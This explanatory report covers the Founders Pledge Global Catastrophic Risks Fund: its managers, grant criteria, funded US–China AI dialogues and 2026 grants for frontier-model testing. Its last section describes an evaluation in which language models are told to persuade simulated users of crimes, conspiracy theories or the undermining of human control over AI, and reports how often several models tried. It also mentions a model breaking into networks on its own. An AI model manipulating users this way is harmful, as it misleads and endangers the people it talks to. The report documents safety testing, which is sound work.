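# The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund as a funder of AI risk work

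## What the Fund is and how it chooses grants

The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund ("the Fund") is a charitable fund that pools money from many donors. Researchers at the nonprofit Founders Pledge decide which organisations get the money. They fund work on global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of harm on a worldwide scale, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over advanced AI. The Fund opened in October 2022, and anyone can donate.

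Founders Pledge began in 2015. According to its *10 Year Impact Report* (2025), the idea, first written in a notebook, was that company founders might give a share of their stock to effective nonprofits. Ravelo (2025), reporting for the development news site Devex, describes Founders Pledge as a global initiative in which entrepreneurs commit part of their personal wealth to charity. It advises these members on where to give and runs several funds, including this one. The Fund's 2025 grants came to about $1.7 million, equal to less than one per cent of the $196 million that Founders Pledge counted as going to charities it recommends that year.

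Christian Ruhl, the Fund's first manager, announced it on 26 October 2022 in *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (christian.r, 2022). He planned for it to specialise in relations between great powers, on the view that tension between them makes several of the largest risks worse. Its scope included AI from the start, covering both military uses, such as autonomous weapons, and "transformative AI", the usual name for systems capable enough to remake society. Ruhl aimed the Fund both at longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born, and at donors who only want to prevent mass death in their own lifetimes. The Fund gives on a rolling basis, while a sister fund, the Patient Philanthropy Fund, invests its money for use perhaps decades from now. Founders Pledge's *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* suggests that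 donors choose between the two partly by how soon they expect the main dangers to arrive.

### How the money moves

The managers use three routes, including direct grants, which come wholly from the Fund, and co-funded grants, which come partly from other donors. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, for instance, a $300,000 grant for AI work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, came from "a syndicate of donors and the Fund". Announced sums can therefore be larger than what the Fund spent. Founders Pledge announced $500,000 for the AI safety group FAR.AI in 2026, of which the Fund paid $400,000.

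For an advised grant, the Fund's managers find and assess a project, and outside philanthropists pay for it through their own channels. These grants can be much larger than the Fund's own. Three advised grants listed on Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* page, dated September 2023 to January 2024, total $5.7 million, while the Fund itself had paid out $3.57 million by the end of 2025. Advised grants are evidence about the managers' judgement and contacts, but donations to the Fund don't pay for them.

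The Fund's managers review possible grants each quarter and may fund promising, urgent work between reviews. Charities cannot normally apply. In its listing on the donation site every.org, Founders Pledge asks them not to send unsolicited applications and promises to publicise any open round. The one exception is the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which Founders Pledge and three other funders set up in 2025. Its first open call drew nearly 500 applications and led to 12 grants worth $5.44 million, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. One of the Fund's ten grants that year, about $40,000 to the mediation group Inter Mediate, came by this route. Otherwise, the managers or the experts and officials they consult must already know of an organisation. This spares charities the work of failed applications, but it also leaves outsiders with no pool of rejected applicants to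 compare with the grantees.

No part of a gift to the Fund goes on staff time or other overhead. Founders Pledge pays those costs from its own budget, which its members and other donors fund. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave Founders Pledge $2.25 million in general support in 2023, and Founders Pledge's *Latest news* lists a further $4 million from the same source in April 2025. *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, Founders Pledge's page on the wider programme around the Fund, calls the organisation's independence "a strategic asset" in a field where a few large funders dominate. Founders Pledge may well choose grants independently, but it relies on one of those funders for part of its budget.

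### Who has run it

The Fund takes no applications, so its grants depend heavily on its managers' knowledge and contacts. Ruhl joined Founders Pledge in November 2021 from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs think tank, and managed the Fund from its launch. He now works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. His profiles under both names, Open Philanthropy's *Christian Ruhl* and Coefficient Giving's *Christian Ruhl*, give June 2025 as his start date. Yet Founders Pledge calls him "co-Fund lead for 2025 & part of 2026". He may have kept a part-time role after he moved, which would mean that an employee of a big funder was helping to manage a fund that advertises its distance from the big funders. The wording may also just be loose, and the published record does not settle which explanation is right.

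In January 2026, Founders Pledge announced Libbie Prescott as the next lead in *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott*, which describes her as a molecular biologist by training who had been a US diplomat, taught at Georgetown University and directed a programme at the US National Academies. By September 2026, Founders Pledge listed a team of three without her. Matt Lerner, its head of research since July 2021, was programme lead. Sammy Martin, who had worked on forecasting catastrophic AI risks before joining in 2025, was applied researcher (listed as senior researcher by November), and Eli Sepulveda was research assistant. But in November, Prescott's Founders Pledge staff biography, *Libbie Prescott*, still described her as "overseeing the GCR Fund". The team list and the biography probably can't both be up to date. Donors of any size should ask who now approves grants.

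Tom Barnes, who worked on research, joined Founders Pledge in September 2021. He spent part of 2024 on secondment to the UK government as an expert on AI policy, and he wrote the guide to AI risk discussed at the end of this section. He is not on the 2026 team list and his staff biography ends with the secondment, so it is unclear where he works now.

### The six factors

Founders Pledge says its managers consider six factors: counterfactual impact, trusted partners, avoiding harm and information hazards, funding gaps, organisational strength, and time-sensitive opportunities. The Fund's page gives no weights or thresholds for these factors, so readers have to infer from the actual grants what each one would include or rule out.

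A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it. Applied strictly, this test excludes an excellent project that another funder was about to support. A group can pass the funding-gap test just by being short of money, even if it would soon have got the money elsewhere. Global Shield, an advocacy organisation for policy on catastrophic risk, seems to have passed both tests. It faced an urgent gap when it was starting up, and Founders Pledge assembled $550,000 from six members and the Fund. Both tests are hard to apply because grantees have a strong incentive to overstate their need and other funders seldom say what they would have done.

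Two more factors, trusted partners and organisational strength, favour groups with a track record. The think tank Pacific Forum, for example, received an advised grant of $200,000 for US–China nuclear talks in 2023, and then $250,000 from the Fund in 2025 to bring Russia into a three-way dialogue. These factors also exclude unknown teams with good ideas, which conflicts somewhat with Founders Pledge's promise of seed money for novel projects. A small first grant is one way around this problem. The Institute for Security and Technology got $140,000 to plan possible US–China talks on advanced AI before anyone had to commit to the talks themselves.

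An information hazard is true information that could help someone do damage, such as the details of how an AI model helped to design a pathogen. This factor would exclude a project that planned to publish such details, and presumably also clumsy diplomacy that left two governments more suspicious of each other. The drawback for donors is that the managers have a defensible reason to keep some of their thinking private, and nobody outside the Fund can tell when that secrecy is justified.

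The Fund makes an exception to its rule of quarterly review because a short-lived opening in policy can justify a decent grant now over a better one next year. Grants don't have to be urgent, though. In 2025 the Fund spent $100,000 on adding advanced AI to a training course for arms-control negotiators, work that can only produce results over years.

### Hits-based giving

Founders Pledge describes part of its portfolio as "hits-based bets", projects that will probably fail but would do a great deal of good if they worked. Ruhl (2023) went further in *Election Candidate*, an appeal to donors, saying that the Fund prioritizes such projects, "often via policy advocacy". In Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, member Erik Byrenius compares the approach to venture investing, where most bets lose and a few successes produce most of the returns.

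An invented case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a think tank wants $200,000 for private talks on a hotline for AI accidents. The managers guess that the talks have a 5 per cent chance of producing an agreement, that the agreement would avert harm worth $20 million, and that there is an 80 per cent chance that nobody else would pay. They multiply:

0.05 × $20,000,000 × 0.8 = $800,000

That is four dollars of expected benefit for each dollar spent, on a project that will fail nineteen times in twenty. Now change the guesses. If the chance of success is 1 per cent, the product drops to $160,000, less than the grant. If it is 5 per cent after all but the chance that nobody else would pay is only 20 per cent, the product is $200,000 and the grant just breaks even. (This last step is a little harsh. A funder who no longer has to pay for the talks can spend the money on something else, and that is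 worth something too.)

Nobody can measure in advance whether a grant's chance of success is 5 per cent or 1 per cent, and results are slow to appear. If ten independent grants each have a 5 per cent chance, all ten will fail about 60 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 per cent, all ten will fail about 90 per cent of the time. Ten failures are therefore poor evidence that the managers guessed wrong. At least one clear success would be better evidence that they guessed right, because it is about four times as likely in the first case as in the second. Donors to a fund that made ten grants in 2025 will have to judge the quality of the managers' guesses for years before the outcomes provide much evidence.

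### Active grantmaking and the Conclave

In active grantmaking, the funder decides that a project should exist, helps design it and finds someone to run it, whereas most funders choose among proposals that other people have written. Founders Pledge's most prominent example is the Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks, a forum that meets at the US National Academy of Sciences.

The Conclave deals with a problem in unofficial diplomacy, which is that no one coordinates the private meetings that think tanks and peace institutes run between experts and former officials of rival countries. These meetings are called Track II dialogues, or Track 1.5 when some serving officials take part. According to Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*, leading Chinese AI experts were being invited to several dialogues on much the same topics while other topics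 had none. In 2024, current and former policymakers complained to Ruhl's team that they could not see what was going on across these meetings. The team then worked out a remedy with the Academy, which led to a grant of $429,000.

The plan is to hold a meeting in Washington twice a year for organisers of US dialogues with China, Russia and India, the dialogues' main funders, and officials from bodies such as the State Department, the Department of Defense and the National Security Council. Organisers share what they have heard, within each dialogue's confidentiality rules, and everyone plans the next round to avoid duplication. The Academies' Committee on International Security and Arms Control hosts the meetings. Founders Pledge chose it because Congress chartered the Academies as an advisory body and both parties will deal with them. Founders Pledge hopes officials will learn more about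 what other governments think, so they can drop policy ideas that the other side would never accept.

The Conclave grant looks strong on the six factors. The host is well established, and the meeting was Founders Pledge's idea, so it probably would not have happened otherwise. But by Founders Pledge's own estimate, philanthropic funding for unofficial talks involving the United States totals only $1 million to $4 million a year. That makes $429,000 a lot to spend on coordinating them, and the money would have paid for a fair amount of additional dialogue. A grantmaker that helps design a project is also assessing its own idea, in this case with no rival proposal to compare it with. Founders Pledge and its members also fund several of the dialogues that the Conclave is meant to coordinate. The best reply to the concern about self-assessment is that Founders Pledge reports that other funders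 have since joined, and they were not judging their own idea. Otherwise, Founders Pledge has mostly published the benefits it expects from the Conclave. It has not yet pointed to a dialogue that changed its plans or an official who acted on something learned there.

Active grantmaking also makes a fund depend on particular people. In a second case, Ruhl drew on his own research to develop a proposal with the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis for a $400,000 project on how to stop a nuclear war once it has begun. When such a researcher leaves, someone else has to come up with ideas of that kind, so the staff changes since 2025 matter more here than they would at a fund that scores applications.

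### The 2024 guide to AI risk

The Fund's AI strategy goes back to a guide for philanthropists that Barnes published in June 2024, backed by a 140-page technical report. *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024) sets out the argument in six steps. Highly capable general AI will probably arrive within a couple of decades, and possibly within a few years. It will upset the existing order and bring risks as severe as catastrophe. The companies building it are racing, with too little caution for the stakes. Governments lack the staff and skill to restrain them, and are open to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer its own regulators. Philanthropists therefore have to step in, and they should favour four kinds of work.

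Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* matches each kind with an organisation to support:

| Priority | Recommended organisation |
|---|---|
| Making the world more resilient if prevention fails | Centre for Long-Term Resilience |
| Improving governments' capacity | Institute for Law and AI |
| Coordinating the major players | Effective Institutions Project |
| Technical safety research | FAR.AI |

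Resilience, the least familiar of these, covers plans for what to do when an AI system turns out to be dangerous, and reliable ways to shut one down.

The fifth step deserves the most scrutiny from donors. Even if companies and governments are both falling short, whether donations can make up the difference depends on what particular organisations can do with the money.

The third step drew the sharpest criticism. On the forum where Barnes announced the guide, Matthew Barnett objected to its account of why companies behave recklessly. The guide treats AI risk as a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the deal, like pollution from a chemical plant, and says competition pushes even well-meaning firms to cut corners. Barnett replied that many technologies have such harms, and that if AI threatens everybody's existence, it threatens the developers too, so fully informed and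 rational developers might have no reason to race. He thought the real problem was ignorance, because nobody can easily predict what wide use of AI will do over long periods. If he is right, the policy response should be investigation rather than something like a tax, which would suit an externality.

Barnett is right that the two problems differ, but his argument does not resolve the first. A developer who shares in a disaster still bears only a small fraction of the total loss, while keeping much of the profit from going ahead. And if a rival will build the system anyway, the developer gives up a good deal by holding back and lowers the danger very little. Rational people can race under those conditions. Barnett also disputed two claims in the technical report. He answered the claim that humanity must align a powerful AI on the first try by arguing that the early general systems are weak,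 so there will be many tries. He answered the claim that an AI with goals unlike ours would seize power by arguing that trade and the law usually serve an agent's goals better than predation does.

Barnes did not answer any of this in the thread. His only reply there, two days before Barnett wrote, told a reader that "advanced AI" meant roughly the same as transformative AI and that he had kept the term loose on purpose. He did treat the racing story as open to question in *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the guide, which includes about nineteen minutes on racing dynamics and whether "the classic story" is true.

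Two years on, the fourth step needed the most revision. Barnes had written of governments that failed to act decisively, but Martin, in Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), describes governments that are acting. The European Union's AI Office was about to gain binding powers over frontier models, the most capable models of the day, on 2 August 2026. In June President Trump had ordered the US government to test such models for hacking ability before their release. The danger was also no longer just a forecast, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos could break into computer networks on its own. Martin therefore asks whether the official response is good enough, and finds two weaknesses. The agencies lack the means to test for the right risks, and a political change could undo them.

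This shift makes Barnett's objection less damaging to the Fund than it was to the guide. Three of the five AI grants Martin describes pay for evaluations (structured tests of what a model can or will do) or for making their results comparable. This is close to what Barnett recommended as a remedy for ignorance, and it is worth funding whether or not the companies are in a reckless race. Of the four organisations in the 2024 guide, FAR.AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience are among the five grantees; the Institute for Law and AI and the Effective Institutions Project are not.

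## Grants for international talks and policy work on AI

In 2025, nearly two-thirds of the Fund's AI money went to unofficial diplomacy, because Founders Pledge holds that cooperation between great powers is "a precondition for successfully navigating transformative technology".

The argument for the grants is that the United States and China need to cooperate on AI safety, because if they race to build advanced AI, each has a reason to skimp on safety and neither can protect itself from the other's mistakes. On this view, official channels are too weak to bring about that cooperation, since they close when relations sour and busy diplomats neglect threats that are years away. Experts and former officials can do some of the work instead through unofficial talks. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000. Few donors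 pay for such talks, and total funding for those involving the United States is estimated at $1 million to $4 million a year.

"Precondition" is too strong a word for international cooperation. A government can make companies test the models they sell in its market without asking any other government, and some of the Fund's 2026 grants depend on governments doing that. But no government can stop a rival from building something dangerous just by regulating its own companies. Cooperation would address that danger, which is enough to justify some grants.

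A critic could also object that the talks might lead to enforceable limits on AI. In *AI Dialogue with China*, the free-market think tank R Street welcomes discussion of shared concerns and crisis channels but warns against moving towards such limits, which it says would let other countries catch up with the United States. It notes that the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Track II report while he managed the Fund, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same treaty. Soviet officials thought America's renunciation of biological weapons was a trick and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ruhl thinks that more contact between experts might have persuaded them it was real.

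The low end of the funding estimate, $1 million for the whole field, is hard to believe. In 2025 the Fund alone spent $930,000 on what it classes as diplomatic channels, nearly all of it for talks that include Americans, and other organisations run talks of their own. For example, the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* builds on US–China discussions between the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and CACDA, a Chinese arms-control association. The top of the range, $4 million, is more plausible but still very little.

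### How a private meeting could change policy

Ruhl complains that supporters of Track II talks speak vaguely of "building trust" without explaining how trust between participants changes what a state does. He describes seven ways it could do so.

Two states that cannot see each other's intentions may each arm out of fear and then mistake the other's precautions for aggression, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Talks can give each side some of the missing information. An expert who has spent several days with the other side's AI scientists can tell officials at home how seriously those scientists take safety and whether anyone defers to them. Even if some of the guests lie, the expert can learn from the seating, the speaking order and the guest list.

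Experts can also solve problems that officials lack the time or training to solve. Ruhl calls this a "diplomatic subsidy". His best example comes from the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The Soviet side disliked the idea of human inspectors checking for secret nuclear tests, so participants proposed "black box" seismic detectors instead. Governments never used the boxes, but the proposal helped revive the deadlocked negotiations that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

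Participants may later join a government, or keep talking after a new president drops the official talks. They can also carry messages in a crisis. A former US policymaker told Ruhl that in 2020 Chinese officials, afraid of an American attack in the South China Sea, sent warnings through unofficial dialogues. The warnings reached the Pentagon, whose leaders phoned their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. This is the most concrete success in the report, though the account of how the warnings reached the Pentagon comes from one anonymous source.

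Ruhl's main argument for talks is that they can get a neglected danger onto officials' agendas in several countries at once. Foreign donors can hardly fund policy advocacy in China, but Chinese participants attend talks with the party's permission and report back to it. Ruhl also argues, drawing on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's history of Pugwash and the Soviet Union, that one persuaded leader in a centralised state can overrule a great deal of opposition, though he admits that China may work differently.

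Track 2 dialogues fail if their message never reaches anyone in power. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a short summary of a longer report, therefore advises donors to avoid dialogues with no connection to policymaking and to look for organisers who can attract the right people and brief officials afterwards. The full report also defends business-class flights, good hotels and subsidised drinks, because senior people expect comfort and speak more freely at the bar. That may be true, but it makes it hard for donors to object to the price of any dialogue.

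Talks can also do harm. Participants may exaggerate their country's abilities and so speed up the race, or get in the way of official negotiators. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, add two dangers specific to AI: experts may spread knowledge of how to build dangerous systems, or reveal what their own side's systems can do. They still think such talks are promising. Ruhl is not very worried about spies attending, since their reports are a quick way to reach the other government. He wants organisers to rule out risky topics, demand evidence for claims and debrief participants.

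### What the grants paid for

The Fund's AI grants for diplomacy and policy include these:

| Recipient or project | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| INHR | by 2024 | €115,000 | US–China session on AI and biology |
| Carnegie Endowment | from December 2024 | $300,000, shared with other donors | US–China AI competition, including talks |
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 2025 | $250,000 | AI talks among US, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese experts |
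| INHR | 2025 | $200,000 | US–China talks on advanced AI and on AI and biology |
| Institute for Progress | 2025 | $150,000 | Government placement on AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 2025 | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on advanced AI |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | 2025 | $100,000 | Adding advanced AI to its teaching |
| Tarbell Center | 2025 | $100,000 | Journalism about AI |
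| Brookings and Hoover | 2025 | $50,000 | Briefings on US–China AI talks |
| Asilomar Dialogues | October 2026 | $100,000 | Talks on AI and nuclear risk |

INHR, a nonprofit with a base in Geneva, runs the best-documented of the funded dialogues with CNAS, a Washington think tank. The talks focus on the safety of military AI. Participants described them to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In one role-play, one country's weapon hits another country's plane and kills the pilot, and the side that fired blames the algorithm. The group quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation when relations between the rivals were so tense. A former US official who took part said this persuaded the Chinese participants that broad principles were not enough. The group moved on to standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents.

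The talks have since produced INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, which contains twenty proposals, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and naming an official contact in each country for AI and biological dangers. Fifteen organisations endorsed it, including a biosafety centre at Tianjin University and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A closing note acknowledges funding from Founders Pledge, so the grants helped Chinese and American institutions agree on a text. However, no government signed it, and many of the proposals are so general that they commit the endorsers to little. INHR also used its support to teach policymakers about the subject at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, according to Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*.

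Founders Pledge's *Global catastrophic risks* describes a one-year CNAS project, funded in 2023, on a possible International Autonomous IncidentsAgreement. The agreement would give countries guidelines for handling accidents like the one in the role-play. Founders Pledge also supported CNAS's work on how the US government should prepare for AI crises. The 2025 grant pays for a forum for the United States and three Asian partners that are important to the supply of advanced chips. Its topics include export controls and safety standards.

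The Carnegie project was a response to fears that the US government would launch a crash programme for advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Carnegie committed to working with AI companies and officials, holding unofficial talks on extreme risks, and pressing for safety in any future partnership between the government and the companies. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) urged the two governments to start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. It noted that Shanghai AI Lab had run its own evaluations and that Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. This advice fits the grant's purpose, but Carnegie has many donors, and there is no evidence that the Fund's grant paid for it.

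The Brookings Institution has discussed AI and national security with Tsinghua University for seven years. The Fund's $50,000 paid for Brookings and the Hoover Institution to hold roundtables and briefings for US officials. Founders Pledge calls this a bipartisan collaboration, and Ruhl had warned that such dialogues lean slightly to the left and risk losing their audience when Republicans govern. This was a sensible use of a small sum in 2025, since the talks already existed and the money helped get their results to the people in office.

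Three of the 2025 grants involve no dialogue. Besides the new teaching, the Arms Control Negotiation Academy is setting up a research group and making AI and arms control the theme of its 2026 conference in Reykjavik. The Institute for Progress grant places someone with technical knowledge in government. The Tarbell grant covers about fourteen stories and a year's salary for one journalist. Founders Pledge stresses that Tarbell is editorially independent, which matters because the Fund has its own views about what the public should fear.

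Founders Pledge also helped to launch the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California, partly with grants from the Fund. In early 2024 the lab showed how top Chinese AI developers were getting round American limits on chip exports, and Founders Pledge says nobody had made such evidence public before. This work is in tension with the thesis, because such findings help Washington to deny China chips, which Beijing is unlikely to see as cooperation. Founders Pledge could answer that any future agreement on AI will need ways to track chips. Still, Ruhl wrote that donors to international dialogues should ideally come from neutral countries, so that neither side suspects an influence operation. Beijing may doubt the neutrality of a donor that also funds research on how Chinese companies evade export limits.

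In October 2026 the lab reappeared as a partner in the Asilomar Dialogues, together with UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Founders Pledge says its $100,000 will support annual meetings, working groups in Geneva and tabletop exercises, and that recommendations will go into UN processes. CNS, the nonproliferation centre where Jeffrey Lewis works, brought over 100 experts to a conference at Asilomar on AI and weapons of mass destruction, where UNIDIR's director gave the keynote. That conference may well be part of the same series. The grant is too recent to have results.

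### How much of the 2025 money went to AI

The Fund paid out $1,676,315 in 2025. Seven of the ten grants concern AI: those to CNAS, INHR, the Institute for Progress, the Institute for Security and Technology, the Arms Control Negotiation Academy, the Tarbell Center, and Brookings and Hoover. They total $990,000, or 59 per cent of the year's payout.

Half to three-fifths is a fair summary of AI's share, which depends on how one classes the three of the ten projects that mix AI with something else. Excluding the Institute for Progress, as a biosecurity grant, lowers the share to 50 per cent. Excluding INHR as well lowers it to 38 per cent, but this goes too far because INHR's talks also cover AI agents and other dangers of advanced AI. The $400,000 project on ending a nuclear war includes some research on AI agents and AI-assisted negotiation, but counting all of it would raise the share to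 83 per cent, which is misleading because the project is mostly about nuclear weapons.

Only INHR, the Institute for Security and Technology, and Brookings and Hoover received money for US–China work on AI, which is the relevant work for a donor persuaded by the great-power thesis. Their grants total $390,000, or 23 per cent of what the Fund spent that year.

### Whether unofficial talks work

The historical evidence shows that unofficial talks can matter, but not how often they do. Ruhl finds a strong case that Pugwash contributed to the test ban treaty. He doubts that it deserves credit for Henry Kissinger's opening to China, which another adviser might have thought of anyway, and he warns that organisers' self-promotion makes many claims hard to check. Pugwash is also famous because it seems to have worked, so it may not be typical of unofficial talks.

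*Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013) covers a wider range of cases in the Middle East. It reports that observers widely credit a series of private Israeli–Palestinian workshops with preparing the ground for the 1994 Oslo Accords, but it concludes that the talks concerning Syria, Bahrain and Lebanon had limited influence.

The political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, whose work Ruhl cites, compared kinds of mediation in conflicts. Official mediation did better than unofficial mediation, and official mediation with unofficial support did about 1.2 times as well as official mediation alone. Ruhl rightly calls this weak evidence. Milder disputes may attract more mediators of every kind, so the extra talks may not have caused the success. Mediation in a war is also very different from a seminar on AI agents.

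Research on AI talks is mostly about what the two sides could usefully discuss. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents to find common ground. Their work helps an organiser write an agenda, but a donor cannot use it to judge whether the meeting will change anything. The field is also small. Stephen Clare, a co-author of the paper, wrote Founders Pledge's earlier report on great-power conflict, and Oliver Guest gave Ruhl comments on the Track II report.

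A participant in the INHR dialogue made the boldest claim for AI talks, telling DefenseScoop anonymously that without Track II work AI would probably have been missing from the agreements Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2023. The participant said such talks had made officials on both sides comfortable with recommending the subject to their leaders. This could be true, but the participant had an interest in saying so. The Thailand meeting took place in May 2024, six months after the summit, so it cannot have put AI on the summit's agenda, though earlier rounds may have helped.

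The first official talks went badly. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, calls the Biden administration's one attempt "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. By then unofficial experts had been discussing AI for about five years. They could not make governments prepare, but one of the main purposes of unofficial talks is to lay the groundwork for official ones.

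### The official contacts of 2026

In September 2026 the White House announced a regular US–China dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue's next meeting was due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Berkowitz does not mention any unofficial dialogue.

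Nothing published so far links these steps to the dialogues the Fund paid for. The subjects do overlap, since INHR's group has worked for years on military AI and the Institute for Security and Technology had money to plan talks on advanced AI. But a hotline is an obvious idea with a Cold War precedent, and many people were proposing one. The institute's own staff seem to have followed these steps in the news rather than helped bring them about. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the September summit had closed without a formal AI agreement, and the White House published its list of outcomes late that night.

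The new channel weakens one step of the Fund's argument. Founders Pledge said its 2025 grants create "pathways for cooperation that governments won't build alone", but within a year the governments had announced one. The channel may not last. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren looked at earlier official forums, such as the one on military encounters at sea, and concluded that they survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in coming. If this one survives, unofficial experts will have a different job. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other, and INHR's group has practice with that kind of detail.

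The obvious objection to all these grants is that nobody can trace their results, and secrecy makes this worse. R. David Edelman, another member of the Brookings dialogue, told Hass that one virtue of Track II is that governments keep "total deniability". A government that can deny using an idea will seldom credit the people who thought of it. One would therefore expect the silence about the funded dialogues in 2026 whether or not they helped.

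Founders Pledge concedes much of this. Ruhl writes that his report "only partly validates" its account of how talks work. In defence of funding them, he argues that governments control budgets and powers far beyond any donor's, that a session costs no more than ordinary policy advocacy in one country but reaches two, and that donors can insist on a plan for briefing officials. This is the reasoning of hits-based giving, and it is a fair case for funding the talks, but it gives donors no way to learn whether the talks are working.

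They can at least check whether the message reaches officials. There is some evidence that it does in the US, whose participants in the Thailand talks met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to report to them afterwards. Asked about the Chinese side, the participant who described these briefings to DefenseScoop said only that "you hope the same thing happens".

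## Grants for testing frontier models and coordinating AI governance

In the first half of 2026, the Fund shifted its focus from talks between governments to the domestic bodies that test AI models. In his account for Founders Pledge, Sammy Martin groups the five grants by two weaknesses he sees in the official response. First, the testing agencies lack tests for some of the risks, a way to compare results across companies, and a record of earlier testing rounds to build on. Second, the agencies are politically vulnerable, and the organisations around them duplicate each other's work.

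| Recipient | Total | From the Fund | From the Founders Pledge community | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 | Manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Six-month task force on the same subject |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | $63,000 | none | Public dashboard of test results |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | $100,000 | none | Polling and media work in the UK |
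| Future Matters | $301,600 | $301,600 | none | Coordination among about 130 organisations |
| All five | $1,164,600 | $964,600 | $200,000 | |

Martin writes that the Fund "directed over $1M", which is true of the total, but the Fund itself spent slightly less than $1 million. (The Fund's page gives $295,960 for Future Matters, which is based in Berlin, so a currency conversion may explain the difference.) Just over half of the Fund's share, $500,000, went to work on the risk that AI models will manipulate people.

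### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

The case for the FAR.AI grant rests on a test that FAR.AI's researchers published before the grant, in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). The test measures whether a model will try to change somebody's mind, while most earlier tests measured whether it could. An attempt is any content apparently meant to shape, reinforce or change a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works.

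The Attempt to Persuade Eval uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, the undermining of human control over AI, and serious crimes. The crimes are physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors and torture. For each statement, the researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user that the statement is right. A second model plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. The two normally exchange messages for three rounds, because attempts become rarer as longer conversations drift off topic. A third model judges whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade, and a fourth identifies refusals. The main results come from the first round.

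The researchers tested twelve models from five developers. All of them argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o attempted persuasion for 59 of the 100 statements about crimes, but refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion in about 30 per cent of cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused. The contrast in GPT-4o's behaviour is the most useful finding because it shows a gap that a company can fix once it knows about it. The developer had trained the model not to help with a crime but had largely overlooked requests to talk somebody else into one.

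To check the AI judge's scores, three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand. The judge agreed with their majority verdict 84 per cent of the time, or 77 per cent on the crimes. GPT-4o's rate on the crimes ranged from 56 to 74 per cent when other models served as the judge and the simulated user. A ten-point gap between two models therefore means little, though the difference between 59 per cent and almost nothing is real. In a small outside check, *reproducing farais study on llms*, Begmuratov ran four open models on the 100 conspiracy statements and found attempts in 85 to 100 per cent of cases.

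### What Google changed, and what happened next

According to Martin, FAR.AI's disclosure of its findings led Google to build its own manipulation evaluations and cut Gemini's compliance on extreme topics by more than 50 percentage points. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a post by FAR.AI's researchers for general readers, makes nearly the same claim about the size of the fall. Their paper compares three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, May and June 2025, and specifies a fall of about 50 points for two of the five kinds of crime, physical violence and sexual assault of minors. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI also sent its results to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose next models made fewer attempts at harmful persuasion too.

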